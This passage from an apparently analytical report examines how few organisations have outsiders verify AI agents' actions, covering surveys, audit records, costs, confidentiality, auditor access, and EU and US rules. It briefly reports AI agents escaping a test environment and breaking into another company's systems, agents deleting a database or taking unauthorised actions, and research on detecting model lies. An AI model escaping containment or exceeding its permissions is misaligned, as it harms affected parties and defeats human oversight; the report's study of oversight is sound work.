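| Occasional attempts to make the system misbehave | 26% |
| A dedicated AI validation platform | 24% |
| External audit or third-party assessment | 14% |
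| No validation of behaviour in production | 3% |

The shares add up to 362 per cent, so respondents chose about 3.6 methods on average, and companies carry out most of these methods themselves. Even a validation platform bought from another firm is usually an internal check, because the company's own staff run it and read the results. Infrastructure monitoring is an even weaker check, because it could show that the law firm's email tool was working on the day the agent wrote to a reporter, but not that the email broke a rule.

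Fourteen per cent of the 101 respondents is only 14 people. If HFS Research had drawn them at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 22 per cent. That range accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for any difference between companies that answer such surveys and those that don't.

The bigger problem is that the question covered AI systems in general. A bank that hired outsiders to test a lending model for bias could truthfully choose "external audit", even if nobody outside the bank had examined its agents. The answer also doesn't show how often auditors came or which records they saw. An auditor who reads the company's own agent log once a year counts the same as one who compares that log with an independent record every month.

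Many of the companies had no agents to verify. Only 36 per cent of respondents, or about 36 people, had agents in production, and the published results do not show how many of them also used outside assessment. The share among companies with live agents could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 14 users had live agents, to 39 per cent, if all of them did.

### Why Dynatrace's figure is higher

In November and December 2025, a research firm surveyed 919 senior leaders in 15 countries for *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a report from Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. All the respondents worked on agent projects at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. When asked how they validated their agents, 26 per cent chose "external/third-party audits or certifications".

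Dynatrace's figure is nearly double the share that HFS Research found, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If both samples were random, its interval would be about 23 to 29 per cent, entirely above HFS's 8 to 22 per cent. Growth over time can't explain the difference either, because the higher figure is older.

The wording probably explains part of the difference. Dynatrace counted certifications and audits in the same answer, and a company can hold a certificate for how it manages AI or protects data even if no outsider has examined any email its agents sent. The respondents also differed. Everyone Dynatrace surveyed worked on agents, whereas most of the US companies had none in production and so had less reason to hire anyone to check them.

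Another pair of results from Dynatrace shows how much the wording can matter. Asked how they validated agents, 27 per cent of respondents chose "recording comprehensive logs and traces", but 52 per cent chose logging, metrics and traceability tools when asked how they monitored them. Some companies presumably keep logs without thinking of them as validation, or wouldn't call their logs comprehensive.

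There is also reason to doubt that a quarter of these organisations had outsiders checking individual actions. Outsiders need detailed records to do that, and only 27 per cent of respondents mentioned keeping them, hardly more than the 26 per cent who mentioned audits or certifications. This is weak evidence, since some companies clearly log more than they reported under validation, but it fits the suspicion that many of the 26 per cent meant a certificate or a general review.

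### Other meanings of "third-party"

AuditBoard, which sells software to audit and compliance teams, found a still higher figure. Accounting Today reports that 40 per cent of AuditBoard's 412 respondents said their organisations were prioritising "third-party model evaluations". If this meant outsiders were evaluating the models, independent checks would be fairly common.

The phrase could equally mean that the company evaluates models it gets from third parties. The 40 per cent would then include a firm whose own engineers test a bought-in model before using it, with no outside evaluator involved. This reading is quite plausible because companies generally do the other items in the list themselves: usage monitoring (45 per cent) and risk assessments (44 per cent). Under either reading, the respondents were talking about models, not an agent's actions. A company could also prioritise evaluations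 without carrying them out.

A 2026 survey by OneTrust, another compliance software company, is similarly ambiguous. The governance activities it covers include "third-party reviews", according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). Compliance departments often use "third party" to mean a supplier, so the phrase may well refer to companies reviewing their vendors.

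Using an outside supplier's evaluation tools is not third-party verification, because the customer still runs the tests and judges the results. In surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat on how companies evaluate agents, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 per cent in July 2026 to 59 per cent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). If a company's agent uses an OpenAI model, these tools also come from the model's own supplier.

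The rise from 31 to 59 per cent is also weak evidence that use of the tools nearly doubled in a month. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members each time, so some of the change may reflect who replied.

### Being able to verify and having someone else do it

Some surveys measure whether a company could verify its agents' actions, not whether anyone does. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) cites an unnamed industry survey in which most organisations could not verify what their agents did across business systems. IDC adds that more than a third had already deployed agents in finance and accounting.

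The unnamed survey is very probably the one in Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows* (2026), because both figures match. Pathlock, which sells access controls for business software, surveyed 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers in May 2026. It found that 52 per cent could not verify the actions agents take across business systems, and that 36 per cent had embedded or were embedding agents in finance and accounting.

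IDC's version is a little too strong, because companies that are still installing an agent have not "already deployed" it. "Most" is also weakly supported by a result of 52 per cent from 286 people, since a random sample of that size would have a confidence interval of about 46 to 58 per cent. Pathlock's announcement is inconsistent too. Its headline is about companies that can't "fully" verify actions, but the word "fully" doesn't appear in the finding.

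None of this measures third-party verification. A company that can verify its agents' actions may do so entirely with its own staff and logs, and one that can't may have hired an auditor who found its records inadequate.

### What organisations do instead

Organisations mostly rely on their own people to check agents. In Dynatrace's survey, 50 per cent used data quality checks to validate agents, 47 per cent had people review the output, and 41 per cent monitored it for drift or anomalies. Dynatrace also states that people verify 69 per cent of agents' decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47 per cent. Elsewhere in the same report, Dynatrace describes the 69 per cent as a share of respondents, not decisions, so it is safer not to rely on that figure.

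ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked in a 2026 poll when people get involved in overseeing AI. Thirty-six per cent said that humans approve most AI actions before they happen, 26 per cent said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 per cent said that people step in only after an alert. Another 20 per cent did not know how their organisation oversaw AI decisions.

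Organisations that have people check their agents often don't check all of them consistently. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents. Its announcement, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), reports that 62 per cent had capable human judgement covering most or all of their agents, but only 23 per cent applied it consistently to every agent. Unfortunately, the announcement gives no figure for outside verification, even though this is the largest of these surveys and one of the most recent.

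Many companies also depend on automated tests before release. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a July report on 157 enterprises, found that half had released an agent or other AI feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure that customers noticed. A quarter had done so more than once. Only 5 per cent fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, at 29 per cent, was that the results matched real-world outcomes poorly.

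Plumb reports that in the August survey of 140 people, 61 per cent of those whose organisations ran evaluations before release had seen at least one such failure in the previous 12 months. The rise from 50 per cent in July may not mean much, because the August figure excludes organisations that ran no evaluations, while the July figure may include them.

The 61 per cent figure is good evidence that passing an internal test is a poor guarantee that an agent will work after release. It is not a failure rate for agents, because a company with fifty reliable agents and one bad release counts the same as a company whose only agent failed. It also doesn't show that an outside verifier would have helped. For example, if an agent gave customers wrong prices, a verifier checking whether it had permission to send each message might find nothing wrong.

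Respondents seem to have reacted by relying more on human review. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems on automated results alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent. More of the August respondents had the final say on purchases, but Plumb notes that the first share also fell within that group, from 88 to 61 per cent.

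When VentureBeat asked in August which investment in reliability would grow most, 30 per cent of respondents chose human review, 26 per cent monitoring of live systems, 21 per cent automated evaluation and 11 per cent safety and policy evaluation. Another 11 per cent expected no increase. The choices did not include outside verification, so a company that planned to hire an outside verifier would have had to give another answer.

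### How the question changes the answer

The surveys give very different figures for how many companies monitor their AI while it runs, as they do for outside verification.

| Survey | What respondents said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, July | Ran real-time quality checks on live traffic | About 25% |
| Dynatrace | Monitored agents' output for drift or anomalies | 41% |
| EY | Monitored most or all of their agents live | 52% |
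| HFS Research | Used infrastructure monitoring tools | 59% |

These results are compatible. Checking the quality of every answer as it goes out takes much more work than noticing that a server has stopped, so fewer companies do it.

Narrower questions tend to get lower figures, even from the same people. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio, 84 per cent said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Third-party verification of agent actions is likewise narrower than "external audit", so asking about it specifically would probably produce figures lower than 14 and 26 per cent.

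Survey results also depend on which organisations are counted. In VentureBeat's July report, 66 per cent of organisations allowed or were building towards unreviewed changes, while Plumb gives 75 per cent for the same month. Plumb's figure excludes organisations without autonomous agents, which probably explains the difference. Surveys that include companies with no agents will likewise show a smaller share using outside verification.

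### Sponsors, samples and self-reports

Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problems they describe. Dynatrace concludes that companies need better monitoring, and Pathlock concludes that they need better control over what agents do in business software. Their commercial interest affects which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

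For outside audits, the sponsors' interests are less obvious. A low figure might suit QualiZeal, because an outside testing company has more potential customers when few organisations already use one. Dynatrace has no clear reason to want the figure high or low. EY sells assurance, so readers should look closely at the wording of any figure it publishes for outside verification.

The samples lean towards large organisations. Dynatrace and AuditBoard set a minimum annual revenue of $100 million, and EY set one of $250 million, or $1 billion in larger markets. Small companies are probably less likely to pay for an outside audit, so a figure for all companies that use agents would be lower. Dynatrace's margin of error of 3.2 percentage points covers only random sampling error, not the bias from surveying only people who work on agents at large organisations.

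The people surveyed were also describing their own employers, and nobody checked their answers. They may exaggerate good practice, and the checks they describe can't cover agents they don't know about. The Paypers reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 82 per cent of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems.

Surveys can also undercount verification. A head of software quality may not know that the finance department has asked an outside firm to examine an agent that pays invoices. Only 14 respondents in the US survey answered yes, so if seven others had been unaware of such an audit, the correct figure would be 21 per cent rather than 14.

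### What share can be defended

A defensible estimate is that about 14 per cent of US enterprises use external audits or assessments for AI systems in general. The plausible range is 8 to 22 per cent, before allowing for a biased sample. Among large organisations that work on agents, about a quarter report some kind of outside audit or certification.

None of these surveys measured how many organisations have a third party verify what their agents actually did, but they suggest an upper limit. A company that had hired an outsider to check its agent's actions should have chosen "external audit" when asked, so the share is unlikely to be much above a quarter, even among the large organisations in Dynatrace's survey. It is probably well below that, because the same answer also covered certificates and general reviews. The surveys do not show that 14 per cent of companies verify their agents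 through a third party, or that 86 per cent have no independent record of what their agents do, because companies were not asked about either.

A better survey would first ask which companies have agents that can send messages, change records or move money. It would then ask them whether, in the past year, anyone who neither runs nor supplies the agents had checked a set of the agents' actions against records the company could not alter. It could ask companies that answered yes which actions the check covered and who received the verdict. To catch overly optimistic answers, the researchers could ask a few of these companies for the auditor's report.

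## Practical obstacles: missing records, cost and confidentiality

No published survey appears to have asked organisations why they don't use outside verification. HFS Research found that 14 per cent of its respondents used external assessment, but published no reasons from the rest. The usual explanations, which are poor records, cost and concern about confidentiality, come largely from people who study or sell assurance. Some of these explanations can be tested against what organisations have said about their own records, staff and budgets.

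### Stated and inferred reasons

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, infers four reasons for the low demand for independent assurance. Pratt lists them in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*: unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what independent assurance can offer, worry about exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of new systems. Assurance providers also told Pratt that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. An outsider can check an agent's actions only once the agent is running, so demand for that check is probably weaker than demand for assurance in general.

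The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also draws on reports from providers, who say they can't get enough information about the systems they examine. The roadmap suggests that clients withhold it because of commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver, or ignorance of the risks. Providers may have to guess why a client refused to show them something, and they hear nothing from companies that never contacted them.

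The surveys of companies cited here cover broader questions than the verification of agents' actions. The AI, Data & Analytics Network reports that AuditBoard's respondents named a lack of clear ownership as the leading obstacle to AI governance, at 44 per cent. In an older study, the UK government's *Industry temperature check*, many participants preferred third-party tools and services to internal ones because they were impartial, but some doubted their consistency and robustness. Burges Salmon's *Barriers and enablers to effective AI assurance* summarises the study's findings in three sectors. Lack of demand was a high- or medium-priority barrier in all three, while the cost of standards was a low priority in one and did not come up in the others. However, a standard costs much less than an auditor's fee, and the study predates today's agents.

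### Incomplete records

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK in October 2026 and found that only 17 per cent give each agent its own identity (Gravitee, 2026). Shared logins make it hard to tell an agent's actions from a person's, as with the fourth email in Zhao's case, and the problem seems to be common. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey in which 68 per cent of organisations could not accurately distinguish agents' activity from people's.

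Only one in eight of Gravitee's respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, and in government and the public sector the share was 8.8 per cent. Salt Labs, the research arm of a security company, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro reports that 12.5 per cent could consistently trace every agent's complete path, from the first instruction to the outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before.

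Other surveys used an easier test and found higher figures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025, and 28 per cent could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all environments. In ISACA's survey, 43 per cent of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident.

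| Survey | What respondents said they could do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier | About 12.5% |
| Salt Labs | Consistently trace the full path of every agent | 12.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Trace actions to a person or system in all environments | 28% |
| ISACA | Investigate and explain a serious AI incident, with high confidence | 43% |
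| Illumio | See and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |

On the strictest tests, about one organisation in eight has the records to support a claim about everything its agents did. The rest could get an outside verdict, but for many claims it would be "undecidable". A company that expects such a verdict may see little point in paying for it.

But missing records can't fully explain why so few organisations use outside audits, because an auditor does not have to examine every agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), another 46 per cent of respondents could trace agents' actions in some environments. Together with the 28 per cent, about three-quarters could have offered an auditor at least one traceable system. A far smaller share uses outside audits, even on Dynatrace's generous figure of 26 per cent.

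The lack of auditing may also contribute to the missing records, because a company that never expects an auditor has less reason to keep records that an auditor could use. None of the surveys covered who writes the records.

Agent inventories are another weak point. Only 21 per cent of the Alliance's respondents kept a real-time list of their agents, while 32 per cent had a list that was not updated in real time, 32 per cent planned to build one within a year and 8 per cent had none. Without a list, an auditor can check only the agents the company remembers to mention, and so can't support a claim about all of them.

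The records may also be spread across several companies. Forty per cent of Gravitee's respondents connect their agents to other organisations' agents, and 97 per cent have agents that call other agents. Only 27 per cent define who is accountable along the chain. Suppose the law firm's agent asks a translation company's agent to translate the summary, and the second agent sends it to the wrong address. The firm's gateway would record a permitted message to the translation company, and the auditor would need that company's records to find the mistake.

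### Conflicting figures on audit readiness

Surveys on whether organisations could pass an AI audit seem to contradict each other. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 84 per cent of respondents doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access controls. Grant Thornton found that 78 per cent of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. But Schellman (2026), an auditing firm, found that 74 per cent of 525 US professionals believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today.

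The last two figures are compatible, since someone can think a pass is likely without being fully confident. The gap between the first two probably reflects the type of audit. A company may hope to pass a general AI audit because it has policies and committees, but an audit of behaviour requires records of what the agents did. The Alliance's question is therefore closer to third-party verification. However, Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

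Schellman's headline is that 74 per cent say they are ready and "only 27% actually are". The 27 per cent are respondents who described their governance programme as fully mature, so this figure is also a self-assessment rather than an audit finding.

### Ownership and money

In many companies, it isn't clear who would decide to hire a verifier. HFS Research asked who owned the quality of AI systems. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents said several teams shared it with no single owner, and 8 per cent said nobody was clearly accountable. Another 22 per cent named the data science or machine learning team, which HFS treats as the team that built the model and therefore as having a conflict of interest.

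This explanation fits AuditBoard's finding about ownership, but it is also incomplete. At 32 per cent of the companies, responsibility lay with quality assurance, risk and compliance, or security, which are usually separate from the team that builds the system and check other people's work as part of their job. This share is more than twice the 14 per cent that used external assessment.

HFS also asked whether budgets and staff had kept pace with the new work quality teams had taken on over the previous 18 to 24 months. Only 24 per cent said budgets and staff had fully kept pace. Another 48 per cent had received some extra resources but not enough, 23 per cent were absorbing the work with what they had, and 6 per cent had lost resources. Teams that are short of resources will probably spend any extra money on staff or testing tools before they pay an outside auditor.

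However, companies do have money for AI governance in general. Schellman found that 90 per cent had allocated funding for it, and 40 per cent of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents were increasing their identity and security budgets to accommodate agents. Both surveys covered wider budgets than HFS did, so their results don't contradict its findings. Together, the results suggest that companies can afford outside verification but give it a low priority.

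None of these surveys gives a price for checking an agent's actions. The nearest comparison is the certification of cybersecurity products under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. A company could easily change its agent's model, tools and permissions in that time, so the certificate might describe a version no longer in use. A check of emails the agent has already sent would not go out of date in the same way, because later changes to the agent do not alter those emails.

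Buyers also have trouble judging what they would get. The UK government found that providers struggle to hire people with the full range of skills, and that no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service certifies competence in AI assurance. Imperial College London found that confusion about what providers offer, slow procurement and a lack of funding held back demand in UK defence and security.

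### The cost of better records

The measurements of hash chains and receipts showed that the cryptography takes little computation. Connecting it to real systems is likely to cost much more than running it, although nobody seems to have published a good estimate. In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, each type of controlled action needs a published specification that lists the required evidence, the addresses of the services that supply it and the format of the data. A hospital can reuse some of this work when it adds a new kind of prescription, but it may need new sources of evidence if it also wants its agent to order scans.

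Some methods also slow the agent down. One is a web proof, in which an outside notary takes part in the agent's encrypted connection to a website and vouches for what the site sent. The website doesn't have to change anything, which avoids much of the integration work. But *VET Your Agent* (2025) found that notarised calls took roughly three times as long as direct ones. In its tests, a session of 32 exchanges took 136 seconds with an ordinary notary and 152 seconds with one inside a trusted execution environment.

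*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) measures the time and money needed to prove that an agent ran a particular safety filter. Running the filter and generating replies inside a trusted execution environment took 25 to 38 per cent longer. A basic machine cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The machine used for the trusted environment cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, which most companies could afford for one important agent.

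Receipts are a greater burden for a busy service than for a firm that runs an agent. A firm whose agent takes 100,000 actions would need less than 50 megabytes to store Figuera's receipts. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would produce about 40 gigabytes of receipts a day and use nearly half of one processor core to create them. The service would do this mainly for the benefit of the agents' owners.

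Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a checkpoint on a public blockchain does not preserve the record behind the hashes. The operator still has to store the full contents of each action and agree with the other parties on when to disclose them. If the firm deletes the email after 30 days, an auditor can later confirm that a record existed but not what it contained.

Managing keys is a further burden. If the owner of an agent loses the private key for Figuera's receipts, every past receipt becomes permanently unreadable. Giving a spare key to someone else would prevent this, but that person could then read the receipts too. Owners also need to hear promptly when a service withdraws a stolen key. In Figuera's design, an owner may keep a copy of the key list for up to 24 hours, so someone with the stolen key could still fool some owners for up to a day after it is withdrawn.

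Receipts are also of little use until many services issue them. Suppose a task passes through five services, each with the same independent chance of issuing receipts. If half of all services issue them, only about 3 per cent of tasks will have a complete set (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Even if 90 per cent do, the share is 59 per cent. The first companies to join therefore pay for a system that does not cover most of their agents' work.

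A firm can avoid some of these costs by choosing a simpler arrangement. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that if two parties have already agreed on an auditor, an ordinary public log or a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper and easier than a blockchain. The law firm could start without any action from the rest of the industry, by sending its client a checkpoint every evening and giving each agent its own mail account.

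### What the records reveal

Better records are also more dangerous to keep and share. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved, and details of its access tokens. A single log stolen from the law firm could expose confidential advice to a client, the names of witnesses, and a description of the systems an attacker would need to reach.

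Companies can record less, encrypt the sensitive fields or delete old entries sooner. Each measure reduces the harm from a leak, but may also remove the evidence that a verifier needs.

Uncertainty about what an auditor needs makes the problem worse. The UK government notes that firms without a clear list of requirements may fear sharing too much and weakening their own security. A cautious lawyer who doesn't know how much data the auditor wants will probably object even to a small request.

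### How much access an auditor needs

Researchers' debate about access has mostly concerned audits of AI models. Auditors with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read the outputs, but can't look inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is not enough. Companies resist giving more access because it could expose trade secrets and private information.

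In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

- In the first task, they estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
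- In the second, they had to detect when a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive.
- In the third, they looked for lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, while further queries and computing power helped modestly. With kinds of lies that the auditors had not seen in training, more access did not always improve the results.

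Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. This is evidence against a general rule that auditors need to see everything, though it supports Casper and colleagues on the tasks where access mattered. The auditors were simulated, and the first two tasks used small models built for the experiment.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Checking what an agent did, for example, may not require looking inside the model.

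| Question about an email | What the auditor has to see |
|---|---|
| Did this document go to this address? | The recipient and the attachment's hash in two logs |
| Did a person approve it? | The grant |
| Did the summary reveal too much? | The summary, and perhaps the client's file |
| Why did the agent send it? | The transcript, including what the agent had read |

Answering the first two questions reveals no trade secrets about the model and very little about the client's business, so confidentiality is a weak reason for a company to refuse. It is a much stronger reason with the last two, because the auditor has to read material that belongs partly to the client.

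Even so, other industries give auditors sensitive information. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on audits of AI systems made from several connected parts, and found that nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. It suggests this may be because insiders have the necessary access. By contrast, regulators in an international programme for medical devices get full access to the systems they audit, although device makers have trade secrets too.

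### Ways to limit disclosure

Encryption can let an auditor read some actions and not others. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch of records from one master secret, then derive a separate key for each action from its batch key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others. The auditor can also confirm, without reading them, that the other 997 records are unaltered.

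Some details of every action, such as the time and the name of the tool, stay unencrypted, so an auditor could pick emails at random from the full list and ask for the keys to those records, rather than let the firm choose the sample. To match every recipient against the mail gateway, however, the auditor would need to open every email record. If a court ordered the firm to hand over a batch key, whoever received it could read all the actions in the batch, which is 100 with the settings the researchers priced.

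Figuera's encrypted receipts also reveal to anyone who reads the public log which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token. Readers can't see the document the agent uploaded, but they might notice that one agent visited a bankruptcy lawyer's portal and a lender's on the same afternoon.

The auditor could also query the data without taking it away. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, calls this "structured transparency". The law firm could run an auditor-approved program to count the emails that had no matching grant, then give the auditor the count and the entries for any exceptions. The auditor would still have to make sure that the firm ran the right program on complete logs.

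If an auditor has to read the material, they can do so on the company's premises or in a controlled environment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a "clean room" in which reviewers use a virtual desktop with copying, external drives and screen capture disabled. The system logs everything reviewers do, so the company can investigate a leak.

On-site work protects secrets, but it can give the company considerable control over the investigation. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.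 METR has the right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, so it could at least warn readers if Anthropic removed too much.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI companies report third-party audits inconsistently and often give few details about the methods. A client who sees only that "an external party reviewed the agent" can't tell whether the reviewer read the gateway log or only looked at slides.

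### When internal checks are enough

Some organisations may have considered third-party verification and sensibly decided against it. Suppose an agent makes 200,000 changes a year to employees' calendars. If one in a thousand is wrong and each mistake takes five minutes to fix, staff spend about 17 hours a year fixing them. An outside audit would probably cost more than that time is worth, and it wouldn't prevent every mistake. Employees would notice most of the mistakes anyway, for example when nobody else arrives for a meeting.

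The need for third-party verification also depends on whether anyone outside the organisation, such as a client or a patient, relies on the agent. If an agent only sorts a company's own files and the company keeps backups, there may be no outsider who needs proof of what the agent did. An internal log, spot checks and a tested way to undo changes would then be proportionate.

This argument works only if the agent is confined to low-risk actions. An agent that normally tidies files may still have permission to delete a database, as PocketOS discovered, so a company has to judge the risk by what the agent can do. Its permissions can also grow. Help Net Security reports that 70 per cent of respondents to Illumio's survey let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier.

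Mistakes outside the low-risk category are already common. About half of the respondents to Salt Labs' survey had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unintended or unauthorised action in the past year. ITPro reports that more than half of that group (at least a quarter of everyone surveyed) had seen an unauthorised external call or transaction. More than four in ten of the group said an agent had changed or deleted data. Keeping checks proportionate to risk therefore justifies some of the low use of outside verification, but the surveys can't show how much, because they didn't compare each company's checks with what its agents could do.

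When the Cloud Security Alliance asked which actions should need human approval, 69 per cent of respondents chose access to sensitive data, 68 per cent changes to systems, 62 per cent financial transactions and 51 per cent granting permissions. A company with a limited budget could ask an outside verifier to start with these actions and have its own staff check routine ones, such as calendar changes.

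## Law, standards and the incentive to adopt

The law usually allows a company to give outside verification a low priority. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new US state laws on AI audits require an operator to hire an outsider to check what its agent did, and the technical standards for agent records are mostly voluntary or unfinished. Whether an operator adopts verification therefore depends largely on whether it benefits the operator.

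### What the EU requires

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as biometric identification, hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the law firm's email agent probably wouldn't.

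Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system. But the article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for a hiring agent. The article also does not require anything other than the agent's own harness to write the log.

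The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (the Act's term for operators) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Suppliers have the same duty under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months is fairly short for a dispute, because a rejected applicant may take longer to suspect the agent and find a lawyer.

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The next table gives the new dates and shows when a supplier needs an outside assessor, based on the European Commission's *Article 43* and the July amendments.

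| High-risk system | Is an outside assessor compulsory? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Yes, unless the supplier has fully applied official standards or specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Only if the law on that product requires one | 2 August 2028 |

The outside assessor is normally a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Without one, the supplier assesses itself by checking its quality management system and examining its technical documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

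Even a notified body wouldn't verify an agent's actions. It assesses the supplier's quality system and documents, mainly before the AI system goes on sale, so it would have no reason to read the emails a customer's agent later sends.

Many existing systems will also be exempt from the new duties. A system put on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents change often, and a supplier that replaces an agent's underlying model could lose the exemption if the replacement counts as a significant change.

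The EU could require more outside verification without passing another law. The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The AI Office, which enforces part of the Act, can order the companies it supervises to retain data, inspect their premises and copy their records. It may also appoint independent auditors to help. An auditor with those powers could check what an agent had done, but the AI Office would first have to decide that the case was worth its time.

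### Rules in the United States

In January 2026 FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published an overview of agents, *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026). It creates no new requirements, but existing rules still apply. FINRA's *GenAI* reminds firms that Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. It suggests they consider how to track agents' actions and where a person should be involved, and it mentions storing prompts and outputs. A broker could do all of this with its own staff and logs, and the guidance doesn't mention an outside verifier.

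An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires only the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must examine whether the company followed its safety plan, according to an opinion column in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). The law does not require an audit of a law firm that only uses a developer's model.

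According to the column, it is also doubtful that suitable auditors exist. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a set of rules and can hire people who understand advanced models, but they have difficulty fitting that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards and independence rules. Specialist laboratories have the technical knowledge, but they mostly test models, and many have research ties to the companies they would audit. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has no licence or register for them.

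California has started to regulate the auditors instead. It passed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as an attempt to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Despite that headline, no company has to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws do two things:

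- From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in California must register with the state, keep the reports for ten years and meet independence rules.
- Auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential as an "independent verification organisation".

These audits examine the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might read some of an agent's emails to test whether an approval step works, but wouldn't have to check a whole month of them. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 likewise defined the audits as covering an AI system or model.

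California's laws offer one incentive, because an audit can help a company reduce its liability if its AI causes harm. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

Other states are at an earlier stage. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification organisations, reports that Virginia ordered a study of them in April and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme.

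### What the standards leave to operators

Operators who want to keep better records can consult several standards and drafts. The next table gives their status in September 2026, taken mostly from Zhao's review.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 | First public draft | Documentation of datasets and models | Documentation of whole systems, including approval steps |
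| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft | How to evaluate AI systems | Records for checking a particular claim |
| IETF's AIMS | Working-group draft | Tamper-evident audit records with minimum fields | The policy and the test for compliance |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published | Security risks, with advice to log details such as recipients | How to carry out the advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | Management of AI within an organisation | The detailed contents of the logs |
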